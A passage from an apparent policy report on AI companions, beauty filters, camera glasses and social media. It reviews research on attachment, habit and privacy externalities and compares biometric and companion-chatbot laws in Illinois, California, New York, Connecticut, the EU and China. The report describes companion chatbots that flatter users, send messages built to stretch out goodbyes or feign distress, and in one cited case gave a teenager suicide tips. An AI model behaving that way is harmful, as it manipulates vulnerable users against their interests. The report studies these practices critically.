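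The OpenAI and Massachusetts Institute of Technology study *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cannot settle whether these users are making a mistake, because it had no group without a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for a month, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less, and the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

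The heaviest users did worst, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and dependent people had been earlier. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may not be the cause. The differences between the randomly assigned groups were much smaller. People who had personal conversations became a little lonelier but a little less dependent than those who talked about anything they liked.

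Studies that follow people for a year also have difficulty showing whether chatbots make them lonelier. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes how Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times in a year and found a link between increasing chatbot use and loneliness. Folk told 404 Media that the relationship ran in both directions and called chatbots "social junk food", but cautioned that other changes in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and more likely to use chatbots.

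*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with other people. The paper corrects statistically for the 63% who dropped out, but no correction can fully make up for losing that many. People may also have turned to a companion because they were already losing touch with friends.

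### Enjoying it less and wanting it more

Revealed preference is unreliable if people keep choosing something they no longer enjoy much. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with chatbots. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmest joked, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed interest in a relationship with the user.

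In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the warm versions significantly more helpful.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. People who talked to the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. Yet four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their mental and social health.

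Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement also fades in good human relationships while attachment deepens. But in their trial, participants' sense that the chatbot understood them fell too, by 1.7 points a week across all versions of the chatbot. The effects were only a few points on a long scale, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The trial therefore gives early reason for concern about attachment, but it doesn't show that companions are addictive.

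Companies that decide what to ship by testing users' first reactions would miss this decline in enjoyment. A test that ended after one conversation would have measured an advantage for the warm versions nearly three times as large as the one at the end of the month.

### Terms nobody read and harms that come later

A person's choice shows what she thinks of the product she believes she is getting. Most of the companion apps that Georgiou and colleagues audited left trackers out of their privacy policies. Using such an app shows that she values the companionship, but not that she accepts the tracking.

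A user's satisfaction is less informative when harms come late. Suppose a service has a 2% chance each year of leaking its users' conversations. A user has a 98% chance of getting through her first year without a leak, and may then reasonably feel that the risk was worth taking. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. She can learn almost nothing from a good first year about whether the true rate is 2% or 0.2%, so her contentment can't show whether she judged the risk correctly. She isn't necessarily wrong to use the service, since people knowingly accept late risks when they eat badly or ride motorcycles.

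### When people use more than they want

Sometimes people's own choices contradict each other. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use. Those participants cut 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit.

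Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits that took effect the next day. 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. Someone who scrolls every night but pays for software to stop her has revealed two preferences, and an economist has to decide which to respect. Allcott and colleagues give more weight to the one she forms in advance, when the temptation is weaker.

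By a model-based estimate, self-control problems, which habit makes worse, accounted for an average of 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. They added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of people did not want to change how much they used their phones.

Cutting back improved the paid group's overall wellbeing slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

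The losses from overuse also look smaller than the benefits of use. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $80 a year. Other estimates put the value of a single platform to Americans at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, or roughly $200 to $1,200 for each of 254 million users. On these figures, people use social media too much but are still better off with it.

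The participants were adult volunteers recruited through Facebook adverts. It is also unclear how far the results apply to chatbots. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This is evidence against treating every companion as addictive, but using an assigned chatbot for ten minutes a day may be a poor guide to a relationship that someone has chosen.

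### When people join because others have

The estimates of what social media is worth assume that a person who gives it up loses only the product. If everyone she knows still uses it, she may also lose touch with what her friends are doing. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, separated these losses in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much each student would want to be paid, or would pay, for different kinds of four-week break, and told the students that their choices might be carried out.

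| Who takes a break | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have asked others on campus to stop too | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| Everyone taking part on campus, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The last row suggests that the average user would be better off if TikTok disappeared from campus, although the first row alone would imply that it was worth $55 a month to its users. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do but would prefer that it did not exist. Trapped users most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. Only 5% of students wanted a world without map apps, so the result does not come from a general dislike of technology.

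The evidence for TikTok is somewhat inconsistent. By the payment measure, 60% of its users would be better off without it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Students on one campus are also unusually exposed to what their friends do, so the trap may be weaker for other people.

Concern with looks may create similar traps. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked Americans about luxury brands such as Gucci and Rolex in an earlier version of the research, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Among people who had bought such brands for themselves, 44% said they would prefer a world without any of those brands. The question was hypothetical, with no money at stake.

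Beauty filters could work in the same way, since an untouched face may look plainer once everyone else's picture is retouched. Someone who dislikes retouching might still use a filter to keep up. Filters might also make people like their own faces less. In two of three surveys, Wei found a link between thinking poorly of one's looks and using face-changing apps, but this could equally be because insecure people are drawn to the apps. If both are true, filters create some of their own demand, and heavy use is weak evidence that they make people happier.

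An experiment could test this by randomly giving some people a filter for several weeks and then asking them about their unfiltered faces. Like the companion trials, it would have to last long enough to capture more than the initial pleasure, in this case from seeing a flattering picture.

### What one person's data reveals about another

Consent covers only the person who gives it. When a user tells an AI companion about her sister's divorce, she shares information that her sister has not agreed to share. Data about some people can also expose others who resemble them. Economists call this a data externality, because the cost or benefit falls on someone outside the decision.

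Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues explain the problem in *Too Much Data* using an example of two platform users, adapted here with illustrative numbers. Suppose the platform gains $1 from knowing everything relevant about a person. Ana values her privacy at 50 cents and Beth values hers at $2. If their data were unrelated, Ana would sell, Beth would refuse, and both outcomes would be sensible.

Now suppose that Ana and Beth are so alike that the correlation between them is 0.9. When Ana sells her data, the platform's uncertainty about Beth falls by the square of the correlation, 0.9² = 0.81, or 81%, even though Beth did not agree to anything.

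Beth's refusal now protects only the remaining 19% of her privacy, which she values at 0.19 × $2, or 38 cents, so she will sell her data for that amount. With Beth's data, the platform can also infer most of what it wants to know about Ana, so Ana's refusal would protect only 0.19 × 50 cents, or about 10 cents, worth of her privacy. The platform can buy both sets of data for about 48 cents. It gains information worth $2 to it, while the two women lose privacy they value at $2.50, so together the three are 50 cents worse off than if nobody had sold anything.

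Neither woman misjudged her position, since each accepted an offer that covered what she still had to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes from this line of research that low prices for data need not mean that people are ignorant or careless. Better information for users would therefore not solve the problem.

The outcome depends on Beth valuing her privacy more than the platform values her data. If she valued it at less than $1, the sale would leave the three better off overall, though the platform would take most of the gain. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that competition between platforms does not fix the problem and can make it worse. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) finds that one person's data harms other consumers when it only helps a seller learn about them, but that they may gain if they learn something from it themselves.

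### Camera glasses

Camera glasses let the wearer take pictures and video without holding a phone, and ask an AI assistant about what is in front of her. Much of the privacy risk falls on the people she looks at rather than on her.

Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*, reports the research firm Counterpoint's estimate that shipments of AI glasses rose by 263% in the year to the first half of 2026. Glasses without a display made up 96% of shipments, and Meta had 94% of that segment, so it shipped at least 90% of all AI glasses. Engage's *Meta guida il mercato degli AI glasses* (2026) puts shipments for the same half-year at 4.2 million, up 127%, and Meta's share at 81.3%. The two counts probably define the category differently. Some AI glasses have no camera, so neither count shows how many glasses with cameras were shipped.

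KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* describes signs that growth in smart glasses has since slowed at EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta. The company's third-quarter wearables revenue rose 20%, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026), but that figure also includes its hearing glasses.

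Meta clearly believes that looks matter. It advertised its June 2026 line of smart glasses in 26 styles, with a range of colours, lenses and frames. But the glasses also took prescription lenses and came with a new AI model, and PYMNTS's *Meta and EssilorLuxottica Bet on $299 Smart Glasses* (2026) presents the line as an attempt to reach more people. We cannot tell from sales figures how many people bought the glasses for the frames, the price or the assistant.

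*The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues, 2025) cites a multi-year case study in which social acceptability mattered more for the early adoption of head-worn displays, and usability mattered more in the long run. This suggests that style matters most at the start, because a device that looks like ordinary glasses removes the barrier of looking odd.

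When the glasses have a camera, the same design is worse for bystanders. A conspicuous gadget embarrasses its wearer but also warns everyone else, and frames that pass for sunglasses do neither. Someone who films for a minute on a railway platform may record fifty strangers who never notice. In interviews that Bozkir and colleagues cite, people expected wearers to ask before recording them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has recommended clearer signs that glasses are recording.

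How a recording is used matters as much as the recording itself. Face recognition would let a wearer or the company identify a stranger. Staff who reviewed clips to improve the assistant would see strangers as well as the wearer's living room. Bozkir and colleagues surveyed 525 people in the United States and 525 in Germany about augmented reality devices that track the user's eyes. People were less comfortable when other humans could see their data, and more comfortable when the use benefited them. The survey asked only about users, but bystanders have even less reason to be comfortable because they get none of the benefit.

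### Which users, and which features?

The case for respecting the choice is strongest for an adult who enjoys a feature briefly, knows roughly what it collects and exposes nobody else. Examples are someone who tries on a filter that runs entirely on her phone and someone who uploads her own photo for a portrait after checking how long the company will keep it. An adult who chats with an AI companion for a few minutes a day also has a good defence. The trials found some immediate relief and no large average harm, though she should not expect to become less lonely in the long run.

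The case that users are making a mistake is stronger for people who say they use a product too much, such as the 13% who lost more than 100 minutes a day to self-control problems. It also applies to companion users whose apps hide where their data goes, however good the companionship is. There is some evidence of harm among people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, but it does not establish the cause. The trials covered adults, so they are a poor guide to whether teenagers are choosing well.

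Camera glasses don't fit either view well. A wearer may have judged their price, style and usefulness correctly, and may never regret buying them. The strongest objection comes from the people in front of the camera, who were given no choice.

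## What do current laws require?

Laws on face data mostly require companies to ask before collecting it. Laws on AI companions mostly require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to direct people in crisis to help. In 2026, California, New York and Connecticut went further and passed rules on how flattering or clingy a chatbot may be with a child.

### Illinois and the price of a face scan

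Many American lawsuits over face filters and photo tagging rely on Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA), which took effect in 2008. Recording Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Laws* (2026) traces the act to the failure of Pay By Touch, a biometric payment company that held millions of fingerprint records when it went bankrupt in 2007. Unlike card numbers, fingerprints and faces cannot be replaced after a leak.

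The act covers scans of face geometry as well as fingerprints and voiceprints. Before a private company obtains this data, it must tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing it, why and for how long, and get their written release. The company may not sell the data and must protect it at least as carefully as its other confidential information.

The Illinois General Assembly's *2022 Illinois Compiled Statutes* gives "any person aggrieved" the right to sue. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the state's supreme court ruled that people can sue without showing any further harm, such as identity theft. Without that ruling, few people could sue over a leak that might hurt them years later.

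In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a company could violate the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act with every scan. A shopper who had paid by face twice a week for a year without signing a release could have claimed $104,000, or $1,000 for each of her 104 payments. In August 2024, Illinois amended the act so that a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way, which cuts her claim to $1,000. For a company with 10,000 such customers, potential damages fall from about $1 billion to $10 million. The change protects small firms from ruin, but it also reduces the financial incentive to comply.

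Some of the largest cases concerned features that people enjoyed. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over Tag Suggestions, which recognised friends' faces in photos, and a judge approved the settlement in 2021. In 2022 Google agreed to pay $100 million over face grouping in Google Photos, and Snap $35 million over Snapchat's Lenses and filters. Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce, and in 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over photo tagging. The companies did not admit breaking the law.

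Google's settlement covered Illinois residents who appeared in pictures that other people had stored, so the act can compensate people who never chose the product. But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against a man who did not use Facebook, whose friends had uploaded pictures of him. The court found that the act did not apply because the numbers Facebook computed from non-users' faces could not identify them.

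That reasoning would also help the maker of a filter that only tracks facial landmarks. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court ruled that Apple did not possess face data that stayed on its customers' own phones, which would help the filter's maker too. Snap settled before any court decided whether its Lenses broke the act.

The act has done less for users of AI portrait apps. In 2023 users of Lensa, an app that turned selfies into fantasy portraits, sued its maker, Prisma Labs, under BIPA. A judge sent their claims to private arbitration, as the app's terms required. People who accept such terms to get a portrait may give up their right to sue in court.

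### Face data in Europe and China

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives special protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. An app or shop will usually need the person's explicit consent. Consent must be free, specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The regulation's preamble adds that consent is not free if a person cannot refuse without being disadvantaged. A supermarket that accepted only face payment would probably fail this test, but it might pass if it also took cards. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

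An ordinary photograph of a face does not get this special protection, so a filter that follows a nose or a model that redraws a selfie as a cartoon may need only one of the GDPR's ordinary justifications for using personal data. The company must still collect the data for a stated purpose and not use it for incompatible ones. This rule directly covers secondary use, including cases like Ever's.

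The GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities, which may exempt many people who wear camera glasses. But in *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's highest court refused this exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. The ruling concerned a fixed camera, so it is unclear how far it applies to a tourist looking around a square in camera glasses.

China's first rules on face payment came from an industry body, the Payment and Clearing Association of China, which issued a code in January 2020 for members that offered face payment in shops. The code called for users' consent and secure storage, but because it was self-regulatory, it had no statutory penalties of its own.

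China's binding rules, the Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology, took effect in June 2025. If another method can do the same job, a company may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity. It must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who refuses. Companies also may not mislead or coerce people into having their faces scanned, and they must normally keep face data on the device that collected it. The measures exempt the use of faces for research and training algorithms, so they would not by themselves have prevented Everalbum from training face recognition on its users' photos.

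The duty to offer an alternative also helps people who simply hate how they look on the screen, because they can pay with a QR code without giving a reason.

### Notices and crisis help

California's first law on companion chatbots, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It applies to chatbots that respond like a person, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for one. They must also have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

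If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also tell the user they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual losses, whichever is greater.

New York's first AI companion law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (State of New York, 2025), took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. It requires a crisis protocol and a notice telling users of any age that they are not talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and every three hours after that. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

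The two laws define companions differently, which matters to people who confide in general chatbots. New York's definition covers only systems that remember past conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems that a company designs and markets mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. California excludes only bots that people cannot use for anything beyond such purposes. The maker of a general assistant is therefore more likely to escape New York's law than California's, even if some users treat the assistant as a partner.

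Neither law restricts what an operator does with conversations. In Georgiou and colleagues' audit, Talkie contacted eight advertising services, and it could keep doing so and still comply with both laws. Operators must still follow general privacy laws, such as California's, which lets people ask a company to delete their data or stop selling it.

The notices also fit the risk poorly. A Californian teenager who chatted for two and a half hours every evening would spend more than 900 hours a year with a companion and never get the three-hour reminder. More importantly, users mostly know they are talking to a machine, and some confide in a companion because it is one. A notice that the chatbot is not human might reassure them, although the company behind it can still read, store or share what they write.

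Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) imposes similar duties with stricter timing. The governor signed it on 27 May 2026, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *SB 0005* (2026), and its rules for AI companions take effect on 1 January 2027. If users could mistake the companion for a person, the operator must either display a permanent written notice or repeat one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to be human.

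Another part of the act, in force since October 2026, is relevant to the anger over OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. It requires companies that sell AI subscriptions to tell customers in writing whether the company can limit or remove any of the product's functions. Such a notice could have warned subscribers that they might lose a model they were fond of, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from removing the model.

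The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists six more states writing rules for chatbots that can sustain relationships: Washington, Oregon, Nebraska, Idaho, Iowa and Georgia.

### Flattery, memory and long goodbyes

New York's second companion law regulates the chatbot's behaviour and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars companies from offering twelve kinds of feature to users under 18, including flattery or sycophancy, emotional appeals, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and any suggestion that the chatbot is alive or has a personal relationship with the user.

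The law covers nearly any generative AI system that holds a conversation. It exempts customer service and productivity tools only if they cannot discuss anything else.

One of the twelve bans prohibits a chatbot from using health or other personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. If a girl mentioned a panic attack on Monday, the chatbot could not ask on Tuesday whether she was feeling better. The ban covers what the chatbot does during a conversation, so it does not by itself stop the company from storing Monday's messages or training on them.

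California's second law, signed on 10 September 2026, is the only one of these state companion laws that broadly limits both design and data. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the law. Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to a bill summary from the news site CalMatters (2026).

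The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets four defaults for children that only a parent can change:

- The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation into the next, with some exceptions.
- It does not send push notifications.
- A single session lasts no more than an hour.
- A child's total time with the operator's chatbots is no more than two hours a day.

The first two defaults restrict capability expansion. The law does little to limit access to the user's accounts, beyond barring chatbots from asking a child to spend money to keep the relationship going.

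Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or praising her out of proportion to the context. They may not sell personal information they gather from a child through the chatbot, or use what she says about herself to target advertising at her. They can still show her advertisements based on her age, rough location, device, and any products she shows interest in during the session.

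Connecticut requires operators that serve minors to have measures, at least as good as industry standards, to prevent manipulative techniques for prolonging conversations. These techniques include excessive praise and feigning loneliness, guilt or distress when a minor tries to leave or delete their account. The attorney general enforces these rules under the state's unfair trade practices law.

The three states would treat the same flattery differently. Suppose a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that their mediocre short story is brilliant. In New York this would probably count as flattery, and the company could face a penalty of up to $25,000. In California the praise may be out of proportion, but a company that had taken reasonable measures to prevent it would not necessarily have broken the law. In Connecticut the praise would break the law only if it were also part of a technique intended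 to extend the conversation.

Intention may be hard to prove. Nothing in OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update, for example, suggests that anyone asked for more flattery. Connecticut's law partly addresses this problem by also requiring operators to prevent a companion from optimising engagement in a way that disregards the other bans. It would be easier to pursue a company that launched a flattering version after its own A/B test showed that flattery brought minors back.

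Connecticut's ban clearly covers a companion that begs a minor to stay or makes her feel guilty. The "one more thing" message, the most effective goodbye message in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, expressed no distress. A prosecutor would have to argue that it was designed to discourage the minor from taking a break, which Connecticut also prohibits.

*SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June draft, shows that California considered defining sycophancy as validating a user's wishes with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. The final definition instead depends on whether the praise suits the context. Someone can judge that from a transcript, without access to the company's tests, but must decide, for example, how much praise a short story deserves.

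The committee relied on research by Cheng and colleagues and quoted a letter from 42 attorneys general that called sycophantic answers "dark patterns", designs that undermine a person's ability to choose freely. A group of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the draft too prescriptive and burdensome.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum made a similar criticism of New York's wording, telling Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. If a boy writes that his grandmother has died and the chatbot says it is sorry, it has arguably suggested that it feels human emotion. A cautious company might make its chatbot colder with grieving children than anyone intended.

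### Checking everyone's age

A law that protects only minors requires companies to find out who is a minor. New York does not accept a user's own statement that she is an adult, so adults who want a flattering chatbot will have to pass an age check, which could mean handing over sensitive data such as a picture of their face. The law limits this risk by requiring companies to offer at least one method that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies may use the information only for the age check and must delete it immediately afterward unless another law requires them to keep it.

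California lets companies rely largely on age information from the user's device or app store. A company that does not check ages must apply the children's defaults and data limits to everyone.

In California, Adam's Law deletes the 2025 law's duties to minors, including the three-hour reminder. The amended section has no delayed start date, and most new state laws take effect on 1 January, so the old duties appear to end six months before the new ones begin.

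### Who can enforce the rules

New York's attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, as the FTC did with Everalbum. The state's second law voids contract terms that waive or burden its enforcement, so a company could not use its terms of service to avoid a suit by the attorney general. In California, public prosecutors can sue, and so can a child who suffers actual harm or a parent acting on the child's behalf.

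Older consumer laws may protect adults too. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had harmed children and deceived adults in violation of the states' consumer protection laws. In January 2025 advocacy groups complained to the FTC that Replika's maker used deceptive marketing and designed its companion to encourage emotional dependence. Such a complaint is a request for an investigation and does not establish that a company broke the law.

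### Companions under European and Chinese law

European data protection law applies to AI companions even though it does not mention them. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023. In 2025 it fined the app's American maker, Luka, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing the data, had an inadequate privacy notice and had no effective way to keep out minors, although Luka said they could not use the app. The fine was for how Luka handled data and checked ages, so an equally affectionate companion could comply with the ruling.

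The GDPR also gives special protection to health data. A user who describes her depression to an AI companion is disclosing health data, whatever kind of company receives it. Some participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study wrongly thought that American health privacy law protected their chats. They would have been closer to the truth in Europe.

The EU's AI Act addresses design more directly. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that seriously impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban protects adults as well as children, but the threshold is high. A goodbye message that briefly delays a user changes her behaviour without significantly harming her. Regulators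 would have a better case against an AI companion that drew a vulnerable user away from treatment.

A separate duty, in effect since August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An app that advertises an "AI friend" usually already complies.

China's 2026 rules on human-like AI grew out of a draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025. The draft barred providers from aiming to replace users' social lives or make them dependent, and from obstructing users who wanted to leave. It also required providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and to get separate consent before training models on their conversations. These provisions applied to adults too, unlike most of the American rules on flattery.

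### The laws compared

The table covers the main binding laws in force or enacted by December 2026. Its third and fourth columns describe only each law's own rules, and other privacy laws may also apply.

| Law | Whom it protects | Limits on use of data | Limits on pleasing design | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois BIPA | People whose face or other biometric data a company obtains | Written release, no sale | None | Private lawsuits, $1,000 or $5,000 | In force since 2008 |
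| GDPR | Everyone | Consent or another legal basis, stated purpose | Indirect, since consent must be free and informed | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | In force since 2018 |
| China's face recognition measures | People whose faces a company scans, except for research and training | Consent, storage normally on the device | No misleading or coercing people into a scan | Penalties under other laws | In force since June 2025 |
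| EU AI Act | Everyone | Few, such as a ban on scraping faces to build recognition databases | No manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Manipulation ban since February 2025, chatbot disclosure since August 2026 |
| New York, first law | All companion users | None | None beyond notices | Up to $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | All companion users | None | Few, mainly on sexual content for minors | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation | In force since January 2026 |
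| Connecticut SB 5 | All companion users, with more for minors | None | No claims to be human; for minors, no manipulative praise or guilt | Attorney general | Companion rules from January 2027 |
| New York, second law | Minors | Old personal details barred from conversations | No flattery or emotional appeals | Up to $25,000 per violation | From January 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Minors | No sale, limited use and advertising | No excessive praise, memory off by default | Prosecutors and harmed children | Main duties from July 2027 |

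### Reward, barrier and misjudgement under these laws

Most of these laws do not restrict the reward effect for adults. An adult who understands what a portrait app keeps and still wants the portrait can sign a release in Illinois or give explicit consent in Europe. New York, by contrast, bans flattery of minors even when the teenager sees through it, so its law removes a pleasure as well as a possible deception.

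Current laws largely do not cover the barrier effect. None of the rules on face data would have stopped Alipay's beauty filter if customers had agreed to the scan. China's ban on misleading people might apply if a company claimed that the filter made payment more private, but it would not apply to a flattering picture alone.

Consent rules are least effective against misjudgement. BIPA requires a company to inform people, but a user can sign a release while a charming design keeps her from thinking about it. Experiments by John and colleagues and by Marreiros and colleagues suggest that privacy reminders make people more guarded, so a plain notice just before a face scan might counteract some of the design's charm.

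A notice behind a link would probably have much less effect, since many of Svirsky's participants chose not to look at the terms. The GDPR partly addresses this by requiring companies to make written requests for consent clear, easy to find and separate from other matters, but people can still agree without reading them.

Companion chatbots also make consent harder to apply because users disclose personal information gradually. A user who agrees to the terms on her first evening does not yet know that she will describe her marriage to the chatbot a year later. California's default of no lasting memory limits how much a chatbot can build on such disclosures, but only for children. An adult gets notices that she is talking to a machine and a referral if she mentions suicide, but neither changes her original agreement.

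## Which rules would suit features that people enjoy?

When a user underrates a risk, a rule can either correct her estimate or reduce the risk until her estimate is roughly right. Reducing the risk usually suits enjoyable features better, because she can keep enjoying the feature without having to resist it or read anything.

In autumn 2026, the European Commission included versions of several such rules in two proposals, which could still change. The KIDS Act, proposed in September, covers children online. The Digital Fairness Act, proposed in November, would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the term "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

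### Keep the data on the phone

A company can let people enjoy a feature without giving up their data by running it on their phones, storing nothing on its servers and training on their data only if they opt in. Many face filters already work this way. This approach counters the misjudgement effect, because users who never think about where their pictures go are not harmed if the pictures stay on their phones.

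It is harder to separate a feature from its data collection when the pleasure comes from the data. *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026), an article from the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, describes a Replika user who mentioned that a friend was visiting. Six weeks later, the companion asked whether the friend had got home safely. A companion needs a record to ask that, but the record could be stored on the user's phone instead of by the company.

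Companies can fairly object that a model small enough to run on a phone may be a worse companion. They also cannot notice a user in crisis if they never see the conversation, although software on the phone could check for that. For features that need a server, the Future of Privacy Forum suggests setting retention periods and protective defaults. Some of the chatbot users whom Cao and colleagues interviewed wanted their data deleted automatically, and one wanted an independent watchdog to confirm the deletion because he did not trust a company's word.

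### Ban secondary use

A law could list what a company may do with intimate data, such as answering the user and keeping the service secure, and ban all other uses even if the user consents. Her safety would then not depend on how well she judged the risk.

People who confide in a chatbot would struggle to tell from the conversation how the company will use what they say. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC and a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris, compares the privacy policies of three services. Replika treats sharing sensitive information as consent to process it, but promises not to use messages for marketing. Character.AI asks people not to share sensitive information, and trains its models on personal data without asking for consent, citing its own "legitimate interests". Snap uses what people tell its chatbot, My AI, for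 advertising, and the chat window does not mention this at the start of a conversation.

A ban would also help people who never agreed to anything, such as a user's sister when the user tells the AI about her divorce. Better notices cannot protect her, because she never sees them.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 12 of the act would ban adverts that rely on profiles of sensitive data, such as health and sexuality. The Commission's impact assessment preferred an option that would also have banned personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities more generally, but Article 12 leaves this out. A company could perhaps still choose adverts for a woman because she sounds lonely at night, since loneliness is not on the list of sensitive data.

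The main objection, which Snap raises, is that adverts pay for free services. A ban could leave people who cannot afford a subscription without a companion. Goutbeek argues in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that funding chatbots through advertising recreates the incentives that made social media worse, with risks that users and regulators will find harder to detect. A company could still sell adverts that ignore what users confide, though it would probably earn less from them.

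Companies such as Replika also train safety software on users' messages, so an exception for safety seems reasonable. But an exception for "improving the service" would undo the ban, because almost any training improves something. Regulators would need the power to inspect companies' systems, since, as *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) points out, little is known about how romantic AI platforms handle the data they draw out of users.

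### Show the cost when people choose

A plain notice works by changing the user's estimate of the risk. Cao and colleagues propose an "empathy label" that stays visible during a conversation. It would show how empathic the chatbot is set to be, and users could expand it to see who can read the conversation, how long the company keeps it and whether the chatbot may ask for more personal details. They have not tested the label.

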